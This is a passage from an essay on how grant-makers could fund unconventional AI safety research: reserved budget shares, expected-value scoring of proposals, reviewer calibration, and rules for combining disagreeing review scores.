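A fixed share can become a maximum, because reviewers for the main budget may reject an unusual proposal if they know money is set aside for such work. A minimum share allows the proposal to be funded from either budget, though the funder would have to tell its reviewers this.

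A flexible share copes best with changes in the supply of good proposals, which can happen quickly. According to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, grant-makers went from having too few good projects to having too little money within a month or two in 2023. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which announced the 2025 call, left similar room to spend more if good applications came in. But if staff can miss the target whenever they like, the share is not a real commitment, and they may cut unconventional work first when money is short.

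A minimum of 5–10% seems a sensible starting point for a large funder. In the model, this range does well unless unconventional work is much less valuable than conventional work or returns diminish slowly. The funder could allow staff to fall short of the minimum if they explain in writing which proposals they considered and why they rejected them. Even a small minimum will seem unfair to some applicants. Franzoni and Veugelers point out that a funder balancing its portfolio may have to turn down proposals that deserve money.

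The funder also needs a rule for money left over at the end of the year. If staff have to spend it, they will make weak grants. If it returns to the main budget straight away, staff who prefer conventional research have a reason to find nothing worth funding. Programme directors at the US National Science Foundation left most of their funding for high-risk research unspent.

One solution is to carry unspent money forward for a year and then offer it to an independent funder with different views. This would give staff time to find better proposals without letting them gain by waiting. The independent funder should be free to return the money if it finds nothing good either.

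### Deciding what counts as unconventional

The easiest eligibility rule relies on a list of topics. For example, a funder could treat anything outside the areas in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) as unconventional. But this rule would exclude unusual projects in the listed areas and admit routine projects outside them. Braun counts some interpretability research as ambitious, but not a project that merely applies a standard interpretability tool to a new problem.

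Lists of neglected approaches also go out of date. In 2023, AE Studio included "provably safe architectures" among its ten neglected approaches, while admitting that they were probably the least neglected of the ten. Coefficient Giving's $40 million for mathematical methods seems to fund some of the same work. If that funding continues, a reserved share should probably go to other approaches.

It would be better to decide eligibility project by project. Applicants could explain in a paragraph which common assumption, topic or method their project departs from, and what a typical reviewer would object to. Someone who isn't scoring the proposals would then decide which ones qualify, before seeing any scores. That person should judge only whether a proposal is unusual, because judging its quality too would move the ordinary review to an earlier stage.

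The same paragraph would help a funder avoid backing several versions of one idea. Franzoni and Veugelers warn that it is hard to tell whether research projects are likely to fail together, especially when their goals are very different. They think a portfolio works better when its projects try different strategies for solving the same problem. AI safety projects often share a goal, so reviewers can at least compare the assumptions behind them.

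### Separate reviewers

Separate reviewers could give the reserved money some independence from the funder's usual views, but suitable people are scarce. A commenter on Braun's post, who hadn't taken part in decisions about funding ambitious proposals, thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate them, and would want the same 10 to 20 of those people to do it. They tend to be busy and have strong opinions about which directions are promising. But Braun said that funders ask leading interpretability researchers about far fewer proposals than the researchers could handle, so some of the shortage may come from funders not asking.

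The workload would be manageable if the funder screened applications first. Suppose it reserved $4 million, made 20 grants of $200,000 and received 200 applications. If 15 reviewers shared the work and each application got three reviews, each reviewer would read 40 applications. Open Philanthropy's team spent three to four hours on each written evaluation of proposals that NIH had rejected. At that rate, each reviewer would need 120–160 hours, or 30–40 hours if a quick first stage cut the number of applications to 50.

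Reviewers from other fields could help with the screening, but they may not know which ideas AI safety researchers have already tried. Another commenter on Braun's post doubted that good judgement in other fields carries over to alignment. Reviewers who are enthusiastic about unconventional work in general may also be too generous. A limited budget partly offsets this because they have to choose between the proposals they like. The funder should also let them leave money unspent.

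### Limiting relabelled proposals

If the reserved budget funded 20% of its applicants and the main budget 10%, a conventional researcher could double the chance of a grant by describing ordinary work in bolder language. The funder could discourage this by allowing each project to enter only one competition per round and not transferring ineligible proposals to the other. But honest applicants who misjudged a borderline case would also lose their chance of a grant that round. A short eligibility check before the full application would let them find out early whether they qualified, with little work for anyone.

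Making the reserved money much harder to win would also deter applicants from relabelling conventional proposals as unconventional, but it could put off the people the money is meant for. This is already a concern with NIH's Pioneer award.

An organisation that adopts a 10% minimum could meet it by relabelling existing grants as unconventional, without changing what it funds. It could prevent this by excluding renewals and any line of work that its main budget already supports. It could also ask its ordinary reviewers to score the reserved-share winners after the decisions are final. If most of them would have scored high enough for ordinary funding, the reserved share is mainly paying for work that the funder would have supported anyway.

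## Asking reviewers for value and probability separately

Reviewers still have to choose among the proposals competing for a reserved share, and a single score doesn't help them much. Suppose one project has a 5% chance of producing something worth 100, and another has an 80% chance of producing something worth 6. Their expected values are 5 and 4.8, so a funder should be almost indifferent between them. On NIH's scale, where 1 is best, a reviewer who thinks mainly about the value of success might give the first project a 2 and the second a 6. A reviewer who thinks mainly about the probability of success might do the reverse, and one who weighs both might give each a 4. The funder can't work out the value or the probability from any of these scores.

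Reviewers seem to pay more attention to what could go wrong than to what could go right. In the experiment described in *Peer review* (2022), reviewers read mock comments from colleagues, and a proposal's risks predicted their scores more strongly than its strengths did. Stephan and Franzoni argue that reviewers who worry about an unproven method often ignore its small chance of success, so the value of that success makes no difference to their judgement. They want funders to ask reviewers for the value and the probability separately, then combine the two with a formula.

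### Franzoni and Stephan's method

The first version of the method appears in Franzoni and Stephan (2021), *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*. A reviewer starts by listing what the project could produce. The primary outcome is what the applicants are trying to achieve, and secondary outcomes are other useful results that might come with it or instead of it.

Their main example is IceCube, an observatory at the South Pole that uses deep ice to detect neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. The original proposal assumed that the ice would be free of bubbles about 500 metres down, which was wrong by about 1,000 metres. The team put early instruments in ice too shallow for the purpose, then realised that it had built an extremely sensitive detector of supernovas, or exploding stars. A form that asks only about the main aim would miss such by-products. Some projects have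 few by-products. Work on the structure of a protein, for instance, tends to either succeed or fail completely.

The reviewer then gives each outcome a probability and a value for science and society, for example from 0 to 100. Franzoni and Stephan split the probability into the chance that the method works and the chance that, if it does, researchers find what they are looking for. Multiplying the two gives the probability of the outcome. Researchers tested the cancer drug ipilimumab with a familiar method but didn't know whether the drug would help patients. With IceCube, it was uncertain both whether the method would work and whether researchers would find what they were looking for.

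Finally, the funder multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results. Reviewers don't give an overall score, so they can't mark a project down a second time for being risky. The funder can also see which of the risky projects would be very valuable if they worked. This would be useful for a reserved budget, which could otherwise fill up with projects that are unlikely to work and would achieve little if they did.

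### Getting the formula right

Suppose a project's primary outcome is worth 100 and has a 20% chance, and its secondary outcome is worth 40 and has a 50% chance. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the values and *P*₁ and *P*₂ for the probabilities. The 2021 version of the method adds the two expected values:

*u*₁*P*₁ + *u*₂*P*₂ = 20 + 20 = 40

Listing the possible results gives the same answer. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 10% chance of getting only the primary one, which contributes 10 to the total. There is a 40% chance of getting only the secondary one, which contributes 16, and a 10% chance of getting both, which contributes 14.

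Stephan and Franzoni's 2023 essay prints a different formula, which it credits to their research paper of the same year:

*u*₁*P*₁ + *u*₂*P*₂ + (*u*₁ + *u*₂)*P*₁*P*₂

This gives 54. The extra 14 is the value of getting both outcomes, which the first two terms already include because *P*₁ is the chance of the primary outcome whether or not the secondary one also happens.

The third term would make sense if *P*₁ meant the chance of getting only the primary outcome and *P*₂ the chance of getting only the secondary outcome. But the funder would then have to ask reviewers separately for the chance of getting both. In the example, multiplying the two "only" probabilities gives 4%, but the real chance of both is 10%.

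Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, make the opposite mistake. They simplify a correct equation wrongly and end up subtracting the joint term. Their formula gives 26. It would also give a value of zero to a project certain to achieve both outcomes, while the essay's formula would give that project twice its real value.

These errors affect safe projects much more than risky ones, as the table shows for two projects with the same expected value.

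| Project | Correct total | Joint term added | Joint term subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes worth 10 each, with a 90% chance of each | 18 | 34.2 | 1.8 |
| Two outcomes worth 180 each, with a 5% chance of each | 18 | 18.9 | 17.1 |

A funder that copied the formula from the essay would therefore favour low-risk research, which is the opposite of what Stephan and Franzoni want. The simple sum is correct as long as having both outcomes is worth the same as their separate values added together, even if the outcomes aren't independent. If a dataset and a method together are worth 30 more than the sum of their separate values, the funder should increase the simple sum by 30 multiplied by the chance of getting both.

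Milestones that build on each other need a different formula. Wu and Dworkin include the earlier milestone's value in the later one's, then count only the value the later milestone adds: *u*₁*P*₁ + (*u*₂ − *u*₁)*P*₂. If a prototype has a value of 10 and a 60% chance of success, and a finished tool has a value of 50 and a 20% chance, the total is 6 + 8 = 14.

### Trials since 2023

Nobody had used the method in real peer review when Stephan and Franzoni wrote their essay in May 2023. That autumn, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, tried a version of it with the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Federation's *Predicting Progress* (2024) describes the results. Experts completed 19 reviews of five life science proposals, each with two milestones. For each milestone, they estimated the chance of success, the scientific impact and the social impact.

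Leaving aside complaints about the proposals themselves, two-thirds of the reviewers liked the process or thought it worth pursuing. They said it separated feasibility from impact and took less effort than ordinary review, though Franzoni and Stephan had expected it to take more. But the proposals were only two to four pages long, including background material, and some reviewers felt they were guessing because the proposals contained so little detail about methods.

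Reviewers also found loopholes in the milestones. A vague milestone is easier to reach, which raises its probability, but reaching it may achieve little. The federation concluded that applicants shouldn't write their own milestones without supervision.

The pilot shows that reviewers can fill in the form, but it had no control group and no money to award, so it does not show that the form leads to better grants. Its report also repeats the subtracted formula for proposals with independent outcomes, so totals calculated that way are too low. *FRO casting*, Metaculus' page for the public tournament, invited the Metaculus community and three professional forecasters to answer the questions too. Their forecasts could eventually be compared with the experts', but the questions assume that each project receives $50 million, so nobody can check forecasts about projects that never get the money.

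Wu and Dworkin mention that Franzoni and Stephan were also piloting their method with Novo Nordisk in 2023. No results from that pilot seem to have been published.

*Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025) registered a larger field experiment, due to finish in December 2025, on 133 proposals to an unnamed funder. Three reviewers per proposal use the funder's standard form. A fourth first lists the possible outcomes, giving each a value from 0 to 10 and a probability, then completes the standard form and can't change the earlier answers. The total is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, with no joint term.

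The most useful comparison will be of the fourth reviewer's standard scores with the other three reviewers' scores, because it could show whether thinking about value and probability first changes a reviewer's ordinary judgement. However, the fourth reviewer always joins last, and people who join late may be busier or less interested than the others.

Bento also plans to compare which proposals each method would fund. That comparison will be hard to interpret because it sets one reviewer's total against the average of three. A single review is so unreliable that the two rankings would differ considerably even if everyone used the same form.

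### A score sheet for one AI safety proposal

An AI safety fund could use a similar form for the hypothetical proposal whose scores ranged from +5 to −2, which would develop a mathematical theory of how AI systems acquire goals. Fund staff could define success as predicting, before training, which of two goals a small model will learn, and being right in at least 80% of new test cases by the end of 2029. "A better understanding of goals" would be too vague to serve as a milestone.

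Even a correct theory won't make AI safer unless developers use it, so the form should ask about adoption separately. Staff could count the theory as adopted if at least one leading developer changes how it trains a model because of the theory's predictions. The project might also produce a set of small models with known goals, which other researchers could use in their own tests.

The form should also ask reviewers what the fund would learn if the project failed. Wu and Dworkin point out that a failed project can save other researchers from trying the same thing, though they left this question out of their pilot to limit the work for reviewers. If the theory makes clear predictions that turn out to be wrong, the fund learns something about every proposal with the same assumptions, but it learns very little if the team runs out of time before testing anything.

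The table shows how two reviewers might fill in the form. They score value on a scale with no upper limit, where 10 is the value of an ordinary grant that achieved what it promised.

| Question | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Whom would success help? | The public, by preventing AI systems from developing dangerous goals | Mainly developers, by helping them fix faults sooner |
| Value if the theory works and developers adopt it | 200 | 40 |
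| Chance that the theory works | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that developers adopt it, if it works | 80% | 50% |
| **Expected value of the theory** | **8** | **8** |
| Value of the test models | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of producing them | 60% | 60% |
| **Expected value of the test models** | **6** | **6** |
| Value of learning from a clear failure | 4 | 8 |
| Chance of a clear failure | 50% | 25% |
| **Expected value of the lesson** | **2** | **2** |
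| **Total** | **16** | **16** |

For simplicity, the form assigns no value to a theory that works if developers ignore it. It also leaves out possible harm, which needs a separate assessment.

A thinks the theory is unlikely to work but could matter enormously, while B thinks it has a fair chance of being moderately useful. If the fund saw only the totals, it would think that the reviewers agreed. If A is right about the value and the chance of adoption, and B is right about the chance that the theory works, the total should be 72. If it is the other way round, the total should be 9. The fund has good reason to discuss a proposal like this, even though the reviewers' totals are the same.

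The reviewers should first discuss the chance that the theory works, because their estimates differ by a factor of eight and evidence might bring them closer. They should start by checking that they are answering the same question. B may be thinking of the small models in the milestone, while A may be asking whether the theory would hold for much larger ones. If they are answering the same question, A can explain where the theory is likely to fail, and B can say which earlier results make it plausible.

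The fund could settle the reviewers' disagreement about adoption by asking people who train models at the leading developers. Their disagreement about value comes from differing views of how AI becomes dangerous, so the fund should record both values and combine them using its general scoring rules.

The fund also needs to know what would happen without its money. Wu and Dworkin subtract the project's expected value without the grant from its expected value with the grant. If there is a 50% chance that an AI company would pay for the same work, the grant adds 8 to the expected value instead of 16. Their pilot assumed that nobody else would do the work, which was reasonable because the projects were chosen as ones that neither universities nor companies were likely to take on. That assumption would often be wrong in AI safety, since the leading developers have their own safety teams.

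### How well reviewers estimate small chances

Reviewers are well calibrated if events they give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Calibration especially matters for unconventional proposals, because a small error in a small probability can greatly change a project's expected value. If the true chance of winning the prize worth 100 is 1% rather than 5%, the project's expected value falls from 5 to 1. The same four-point error in the safer project, from 80% to 76%, only reduces its expected value from 4.8 to about 4.6.

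Checking reviewers' estimates of small probabilities takes many projects. If a fund supports 20 projects that each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 36%. If each project's true chance of success is 1%, the chance that they all fail is 82%. After 20 failures, the fund still couldn't be confident which figure was right. With 100 projects, the chance of total failure would be 0.6% in the first case and 37% in the second, but few AI safety funds will make 100 comparable high-risk grants.

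There is little direct evidence on reviewers' probability estimates, but there is some on whether their ordinary scores predict results. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, found that the scores were, overall, poor predictors of funded projects' later publications, citations and wider influence. They studied 16,636 reviews of proposals submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation between 2012 and 2018, and tried to correct for the lack of such results for rejected projects.

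Scores from specialists, whose own publications resembled the proposal, did predict success. But they were accurate mainly when low, while high scores had large errors and tended to overestimate the project. This is worrying for a fund that plans to act on one specialist's enthusiasm, although no one in the study was asked for a probability.

A randomised trial should give better evidence. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) describes a plan to give biomedical researchers proposals either close to their own work or further from it, and compare their predictions with what the projects achieved. The minimum sample was 490 predictions. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) gives mid-March 2026 as the trial's expected end date. It also notes that in other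 fields, knowing a topic well gives people little or no advantage in forecasting it.

An AI safety fund can check reviewers' forecasts sooner by asking about earlier and likelier events, such as whether the team will have a working prototype within a year. The fund could then see which reviewers are generally overconfident, though someone who judges 60% chances well may still judge 2% chances poorly. In 2023, Open Philanthropy was the only grant-maker Wu and Dworkin knew of that had publicised its use of internal forecasts about grants, but these did not directly influence its funding decisions.

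Reviewers should also say where each probability comes from. An estimate of 20% might mean that similar methods have worked one time in five, or it might be a guess about something nobody has tried. The formula treats the two estimates as equal. Franzoni and Stephan suggest borrowing techniques from climate research and risk analysis, where experts give a range as well as a best estimate. When a project's estimates are largely guesses, paying for a small test first may be better than asking for more opinions.

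### Values without a common unit

A fund can eventually check whether a theory predicted the models' goals, but it may never learn how valuable that prediction was. A scale from 0 to 100 also limits how much value a reviewer can record. If an ordinary successful project scores 10, the reviewer can't rate any project as more than ten times as valuable.

The Federation of American Scientists used a scale from 1 to 10 on which each point doubles the impact, so a 10 is worth 512 times as much as a 1. To give reviewers a reference point, it asked a small group of life scientists to rate the scientific impact of NIH's average R01 grant. They gave it 5.2, plus or minus 1.5. On this scale, a score of 6.7 represents eight times as much impact as a score of 3.7. Scientists' values for an unconventional grant will probably differ more, because the R01 is a familiar type of grant.

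An AI safety fund has no equivalent of the average R01, but it could choose three or four completed grants that all its reviewers know and give each a fixed value. Reviewers would then say how many of those grants they would give up for the new project. These comparisons would make the numbers easier to interpret, but reviewers would still disagree about where the danger from AI comes from.

Another option is to replace value with something observable. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, produced forecasts for 18 organisations that a donor might support, at three funding levels each, and says the whole exercise cost $57. People can disagree about how much good a law to protect AI whistleblowers would do, so the company suggests predicting whether an influential person in the field will take up the work. Anyone can check such a prediction, but it measures influence, and an unconventional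 project could be right and still fail to impress influential people.

### False precision and working backwards

A computed total looks more exact than it is. Suppose Reviewer A puts a theory's chance of working between 2% and 10%, and its value if it works between 100 and 400. The theory's expected value could then be anywhere from 2 to 40, so the difference between a total of 16 and a total of 17 is meaningless. A fund should sort totals into a few broad bands and treat the proposals within each band as equal.

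The form is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the fund usually supports proposals with totals of 20 or more, and Reviewer A wants this one funded. Reviewer A could reach that total by raising either its value from 200 to 300 or the theory's chance of working from 5% to 7.5%. Neither change would look suspicious, and a reviewer might make one without intending to deceive.

Reviewers using Bento's form can't revise their first answers to match their overall score, but they can still decide on that score before they start. The Federation of American Scientists didn't tell its reviewers that it would calculate a total. This made it harder for them to aim for a particular total, but one reviewer complained that the form had no question about whether the project was worth the opportunity cost. Regular reviewers would also soon work out the formula.

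It would be safer to have different people answer the two questions, so that no single reviewer controls the total score. Technical reviewers could estimate the chance that the theory works without seeing anyone's estimate of its value, while others judge its value assuming it works.

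## Combining scores when reviewers disagree

A funder has to turn several reviewers' scores for each proposal into a ranking. Most funders take the average, which puts a proposal with three 7s ahead of one with two 9s and a 2. Other rules reverse that order, so a funder should know which proposals a rule favours before adopting it.

### Six rules and four proposals

Suppose an AI safety fund can afford one of four proposals, A to D. Three reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 9, where 9 is best. The reviewer who gave D a 5 usually scores two points below colleagues reading the same proposals. The other reviewers are neither harsh nor lenient.

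| Rule | A (7, 7, 7) | B (9, 9, 2) | C (9, 5, 5) | D (8, 7, 5) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 | A |
| Median | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 | B |
| Mean plus 0.1 per unit of variance | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 6.8 | B |
| Highest score | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 | B and C |
| Share of scores that are 8 or 9 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | B |
| Mean after correcting for harshness | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7.3 | D |

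The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. It is zero for A and 10.9 for B, so B's bonus is about 1.1 points. (Statisticians often divide by one less than the number of scores, which would give B a variance of 16.3 and a total of 8.3. A fund that uses a bonus has to say which version it means.)

The median is the middle score, so it doesn't matter how low B's third score is. Using the median protects a proposal from one hostile reviewer, but it also discounts one enthusiast's score, which is why C comes last. Only the highest-score rule ranks C first, tied with B.

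Correcting for harshness helps D because different reviewers read different proposals. If the same three reviewers had read all four, the correction would have raised every mean by the same amount and left the ranking unchanged.

All six rules use the scores as given. Suppose instead that each extra point doubles a proposal's value, as on the scale that the Federation of American Scientists used. If a score of 1 is worth 1, a 7 is worth 64 and a 9 is worth 256. The average values are then 64 for A, 171 for B, 96 for C and 69 for D, so A falls from first to last even without a bonus for disagreement. A variance bonus has roughly the same effect. A bonus of 0.1 per unit of variance corresponds to assuming that each extra point raises a proposal's value by about 22%.

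### What scientists say they prefer

The bonus of 0.1 comes from *Choose Your Moments* (2023), in which Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked biomedical scientists to choose between projects with different sets of scores. They contacted 6,678 people who had held NIH grants between 2012 and 2016. Of these, 313 completed the first experiment and 250 the second, fewer than one in ten in total.

In the first experiment, each scientist played the NIH official who chooses among reviewed proposals, and ranked four projects in each of four rounds. The titles and abstracts came from real grants, but Carson and colleagues invented the scores. They gave each project thirty scores by repeating a set of ten three times. The scientists also saw the average and spread of each project's scores.

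The average score mattered most. Raising it by one standard deviation increased the chance that a scientist chose the project by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. Raising the variance of the scores by one standard deviation increased it by 1.8 percentage points. Carson and colleagues conclude that the scientists would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance.

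That rate may be too high for a fund to copy. It is the ratio of two coefficients in their model, 0.083 for variance and 0.82 for the average, both measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation of the average was about 0.8 points, so the rate would be 0.1 in points only if one standard deviation of the variance were also about 0.8 units. But the projects included variances as far apart as 2.3 and 9.5. If the standard deviation of the variance was 3, the bonus should be about 0.027 points per unit of variance, and A would beat B by 7.00 to 6.96.

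The scientists also preferred scores with a few very high values and the rest near the middle, as in proposal C. They showed no added preference for two-peaked scores, where reviewers split into opposing camps, as they come close to doing on proposal B. However, few of the projects had two-peaked scores, and the estimate is rough.

The scientists gave a single bad score about as much weight as a single good one, so changing a 5 to a 1 hurt a project about as much as changing a 5 to a 9 helped it. Real funding decisions may be less balanced. Carson and colleagues cite Jerrim and de Vries (2020), a study of a British social science funder in which one negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even when the other reviews were good.

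Scientists tolerated disagreement more when they knew the subject. Carson and colleagues used the NIH's indexing terms to measure how closely each project matched the scientist's own grants. When the match was average, scientists gave the variance in scores about a tenth as much weight as the average score. The figure rose to 16% when the match was one standard deviation closer, and fell to almost nothing when it was one standard deviation further away. This pattern appeared only among the 169 scientists who said they always looked at the abstracts. The other 144 said they rarely or never did, so nearly half the sample ranked projects mostly by their titles and scores.

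In the second experiment, scientists picked four projects out of ten, then dropped one after a budget cut and added one after a budget increase. The project they dropped tended to have more disputed scores than the three they kept, but the projects they added were no more disputed than the ones they left out. If grant-makers behave the same way, disputed projects will be cut first when budgets shrink and won't necessarily be restored when budgets grow. This is a reason to set aside a fixed share of the budget for them in advance.

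Carson and colleagues then applied the scientists' preferences to four sets of scores, including those from Pier and colleagues' recreation of NIH review. About 10% of funding decisions changed when they used the preferences of the scientists closest to each subject, and about 5% changed when they used the whole sample's. Some of these changes only broke ties. In Pier's data, for example, five proposals shared an average score of 7, with variances from 0.7 to 4.7. Carson and colleagues suggest that using variance only to break ties would come close to what the scientists wanted.

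These experiments show what scientists prefer but not which projects succeed, and the scientists had no money of their own at stake. They also judged disagreement from thirty scores, whereas an AI safety fund might have three or four.

### Whether disputed work turns out to matter more

Barnett and colleagues found no link between reviewer disagreement and later citations, but their sample contained almost no projects that a lone reviewer had championed. The machine learning conference ICLR offers a fuller range of cases because it also publishes the scores of rejected papers.

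Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tested whether review scores predicted which ICLR papers would change the direction of later research. The measure gives each paper two positions on a map of citations, one based on the work that led to it and one based on the work that followed from it. The further apart they are, the more the paper counts as having redirected its field. Neither the average of a paper's review scores nor their variance predicted this, with correlations of −0.003 and −0.005. Accepted and rejected papers scored equally well on the measure.

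This is the closest evidence to AI safety, but it only weakly supports ignoring variance in particular, since the average score did no better. The measure is also imperfect, since it ranked one prize-winning paper in the bottom 10% because later work stayed close to what preceded the paper. It counts only citations between ICLR submissions, and 71% of rejected papers never reappeared anywhere that Huang could find. Safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error while limiting harmful behaviour, was among the topics whose papers reviewers scored lowest relative to how much they later redirected research.

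In contrast, an earlier study, *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021), found that highly cited conference papers were more likely to have had widely spread scores. It included rejected papers, so it could pick up work that one reviewer loved and another thought unrealistic. But citations also depend on how many people work on a topic, and a crowded topic might attract both more citations and more disagreement among reviewers.

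Averaging has problems too. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) adjusted the scores from the 2014 NeurIPS experiment for harsh and lenient reviewers. The adjusted scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, and only a weak one among rejected papers. If scores contain so little information about which good papers will matter, a fund choosing among its best proposals shouldn't expect a new formula for combining them to change its results dramatically.

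### How noise affects each rule

Three scores are enough for a rough average but not for a useful variance. Suppose reviewers' errors follow a bell curve and every proposal would have a variance of 4 across all qualified reviewers, so that all are equally disputed. With three reviewers, a tenth of proposals would show a variance below 0.4 and another tenth a variance above 9.2. A bonus of 0.1 points per unit of variance would then separate those two groups by almost a point, though neither is more disputed. The middle 80% of variances would run from 1.9 to 6.5 with ten reviewers and from 2.7 to 5.4 with thirty. A fund with three or four reviewers could still use variance to break ties, but this would be little better than drawing lots.

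The highest score is biased upwards, because when several reviewers make independent errors around the same true value, the highest of their scores is usually too high. With three reviewers, it exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten by 1.54. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a proposal with ten reviewers will beat an identical one with three by about a point on average, though the top of the scale limits this for very good proposals. Giving every proposal the same number of reviewers removes that unfairness, but ranking by the highest score still favours proposals whose reviewers happen to be erratic.

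Enthusiasts may also share a bias, and a highest-score rule would then act on their inflated scores. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that the specialists who overrated proposals at the Novo Nordisk Foundation may have exaggerated the importance of their own area, looked for confirmation of what they already believed, or promoted weak proposals to bring money into their field. A taste for novel research didn't seem to be the cause.

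Counting top scores (8 or 9) is less sensitive to any one reviewer, but it discards most of the information. A proposal scoring 7, 7 and 7 gets a count of zero, the same as one scoring 1, 1 and 1. The method also needs more than three reviewers. If 30% of all qualified reviewers would give a proposal a top score, the chance that none of three reviewers does so is 34%, compared with 3% for ten reviewers.

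The median also loses some information. When errors follow a bell curve, the median of three scores is only about as accurate as the mean of 2.2 scores. That small loss of accuracy is worth accepting only if the fund expects an occasional wild score.

The simplest correction for harshness described in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) estimates how far each reviewer's scores sit above or below the others' and subtracts the difference. A more flexible one also allows for reviewers who use only part of the scale, so a 6 from someone who never scores higher counts as top marks.

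Correcting for reviewers' harshness usually brings only a small gain, because harshness causes little of the disagreement. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) quotes figures for NeurIPS in 2014. With the variance due to differences between papers set to 1, the variance due to harshness was 0.19 and the remaining variance was 1.01. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the average of three reviews a reliability of 0.71. Removing all the harshness would raise it to 0.75, while adding a fourth reviewer instead would raise it to 0.77. Hesselberg and colleagues estimated an even smaller benefit from removing harshness at the Norwegian funders.

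Feliciani, Morreau and colleagues (2022) came to a similar conclusion in *Designing grant-review panels for better funding decisions*, using a computer simulation based on a national funder's procedures. Differences in grading standards hardly affected how often simulated panels made the correct choice. Giving reviewers more grades to choose from helped more. A choice counted as correct if it matched an elite panel's, so the simulation can't show whether a panel would recognise a good idea that the elite panel had missed.

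A small fund may also lack the data to estimate harshness. If the gap between a manager's scores and colleagues' scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, an estimate of the manager's harshness from five shared proposals has a standard error of about 0.9 points. With fifty, it falls to about 0.3. With only a few shared proposals, the correction could add as much error as it removes. It also can't help when a reviewer is harsh only on unconventional work, because that reviewer's overall average may look normal.

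### Reviewers who know the rule

A reviewer who knows how the fund combines scores can sway the outcome by scoring dishonestly. If the fund uses the mean, a reviewer can lower a good proposal's score more than they can raise it. If a proposal has scores of 7, 7 and 7, one reviewer who switches to a 1 lowers the mean by two points, while one who switches to a 9 raises it by only two-thirds of a point. Carson and colleagues cite a guide to NIH applications that describes reviewers inflating the scores of projects they liked and lowering those of competing projects, which can split a proposal's scores into a high group and a low group. NIH has since changed its scoring system in ways that made such splits less common.

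A variance bonus increases the reward for exaggeration. Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 5 and a third thinks it deserves 7. By scoring it 9 instead, the third reviewer raises the mean by 0.67 and the bonus by 0.27.

If the bonus for variance is large enough, a worse review can raise a proposal's total. At 0.2 per unit of variance, scores of 9, 9 and 5 produce a total of 8.4, while scores of 9, 9 and 2 produce 8.8. With a bonus of *λ* per unit, lowering a score raises the total once that score is more than 1/(2*λ*) points below the mean. That is 2.5 points for a bonus of 0.2 and five points for a bonus of 0.1. Averaging values on a scale where each point is worth more than the last also favours disputed proposals, but a lower score always lowers the average.

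In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) studied a family of rules for turning reviewers' judgements on separate criteria into an overall recommendation. They tested the rules against three requirements. Efficiency requires that a paper rank at least as high as another if its scores, sorted and compared one by one, are at least as good. Consensus requires that when all reviewers give a paper the same score, that score is the result. Strategyproofness requires that no reviewer can pull the result closer to their own opinion by misreporting it. Only one rule in the family meets all three requirements. When every reviewer reads every paper and reviewers differ only in how they weigh the criteria, that rule gives each paper the median of its reviewers' recommendations.

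The median resists exaggeration. If two reviewers give 5 and 6 and the third honestly thinks the proposal deserves an 8, the median is 6, and it stays at 6 if the third reports a 9 instead. But this protects the fund only against reviewers who want the result to match their opinion. A rival who wants the proposal to fail can still lower the median. If the honest scores are 5, 7 and 9, the reviewer who would have given the 7 can report a 1 and bring the median down to 5.

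Unfair scoring by rivals is a particular risk when applicants review one another, as they did in the Volkswagen Foundation's trial. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) notes that when scores are averaged, an applicant can follow a fixed strategy, such as giving good competitors low scores. If reviewers must rank the submissions instead, the best way to cheat depends on where the applicant's own work stands, which the applicant may not know.

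A more reliable defence is to stop reviewers from affecting their own chances. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) defines a procedure as strategyproof if no reviewer can change the outcome for work in which they have a conflict of interest. A fund could split its applicants into two groups, have each group review the other's proposals, and fix the number of grants for each group beforehand, so that applicants would gain nothing by marking down the proposals they review. However, the best-qualified reviewer for a proposal may be in the same group as its applicant, as Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*. That could be a serious loss in AI safety, where only a handful of people may understand an unusual agenda.

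### Choosing a rule by the cause of the disagreement

Reviewers can give the same three scores for different reasons, so a fund will do better to find out why its reviewers disagree than to apply one formula to every proposal.

| Why reviewers disagree | How to combine their scores |
|---|---|
| Random error | Take the mean, with more reviewers if possible |
| An occasional wild or hostile score | Take the median |
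| One reviewer is harsh with everyone | Correct for harshness, then take the mean |
| One reviewer knows something the others don't | Share the information and rescore first |
| Reviewers weigh the criteria differently | Apply one set of weights to everyone's criteria scores |
| Reviewers give different chances of success | Combine the probabilities separately from the values |
| Reviewers have different views of how AI becomes dangerous | Average within each view, then weight the views |

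Stafford compares averaging scores to averaging guesses of the Eiffel Tower's height, which works only if the guesses scatter around the true height. Scores based on a factual objection don't scatter this way. If B's score of 2 comes from a reviewer who found a fatal error in a proof, the right score is close to 2, and both the mean and the median are badly wrong.

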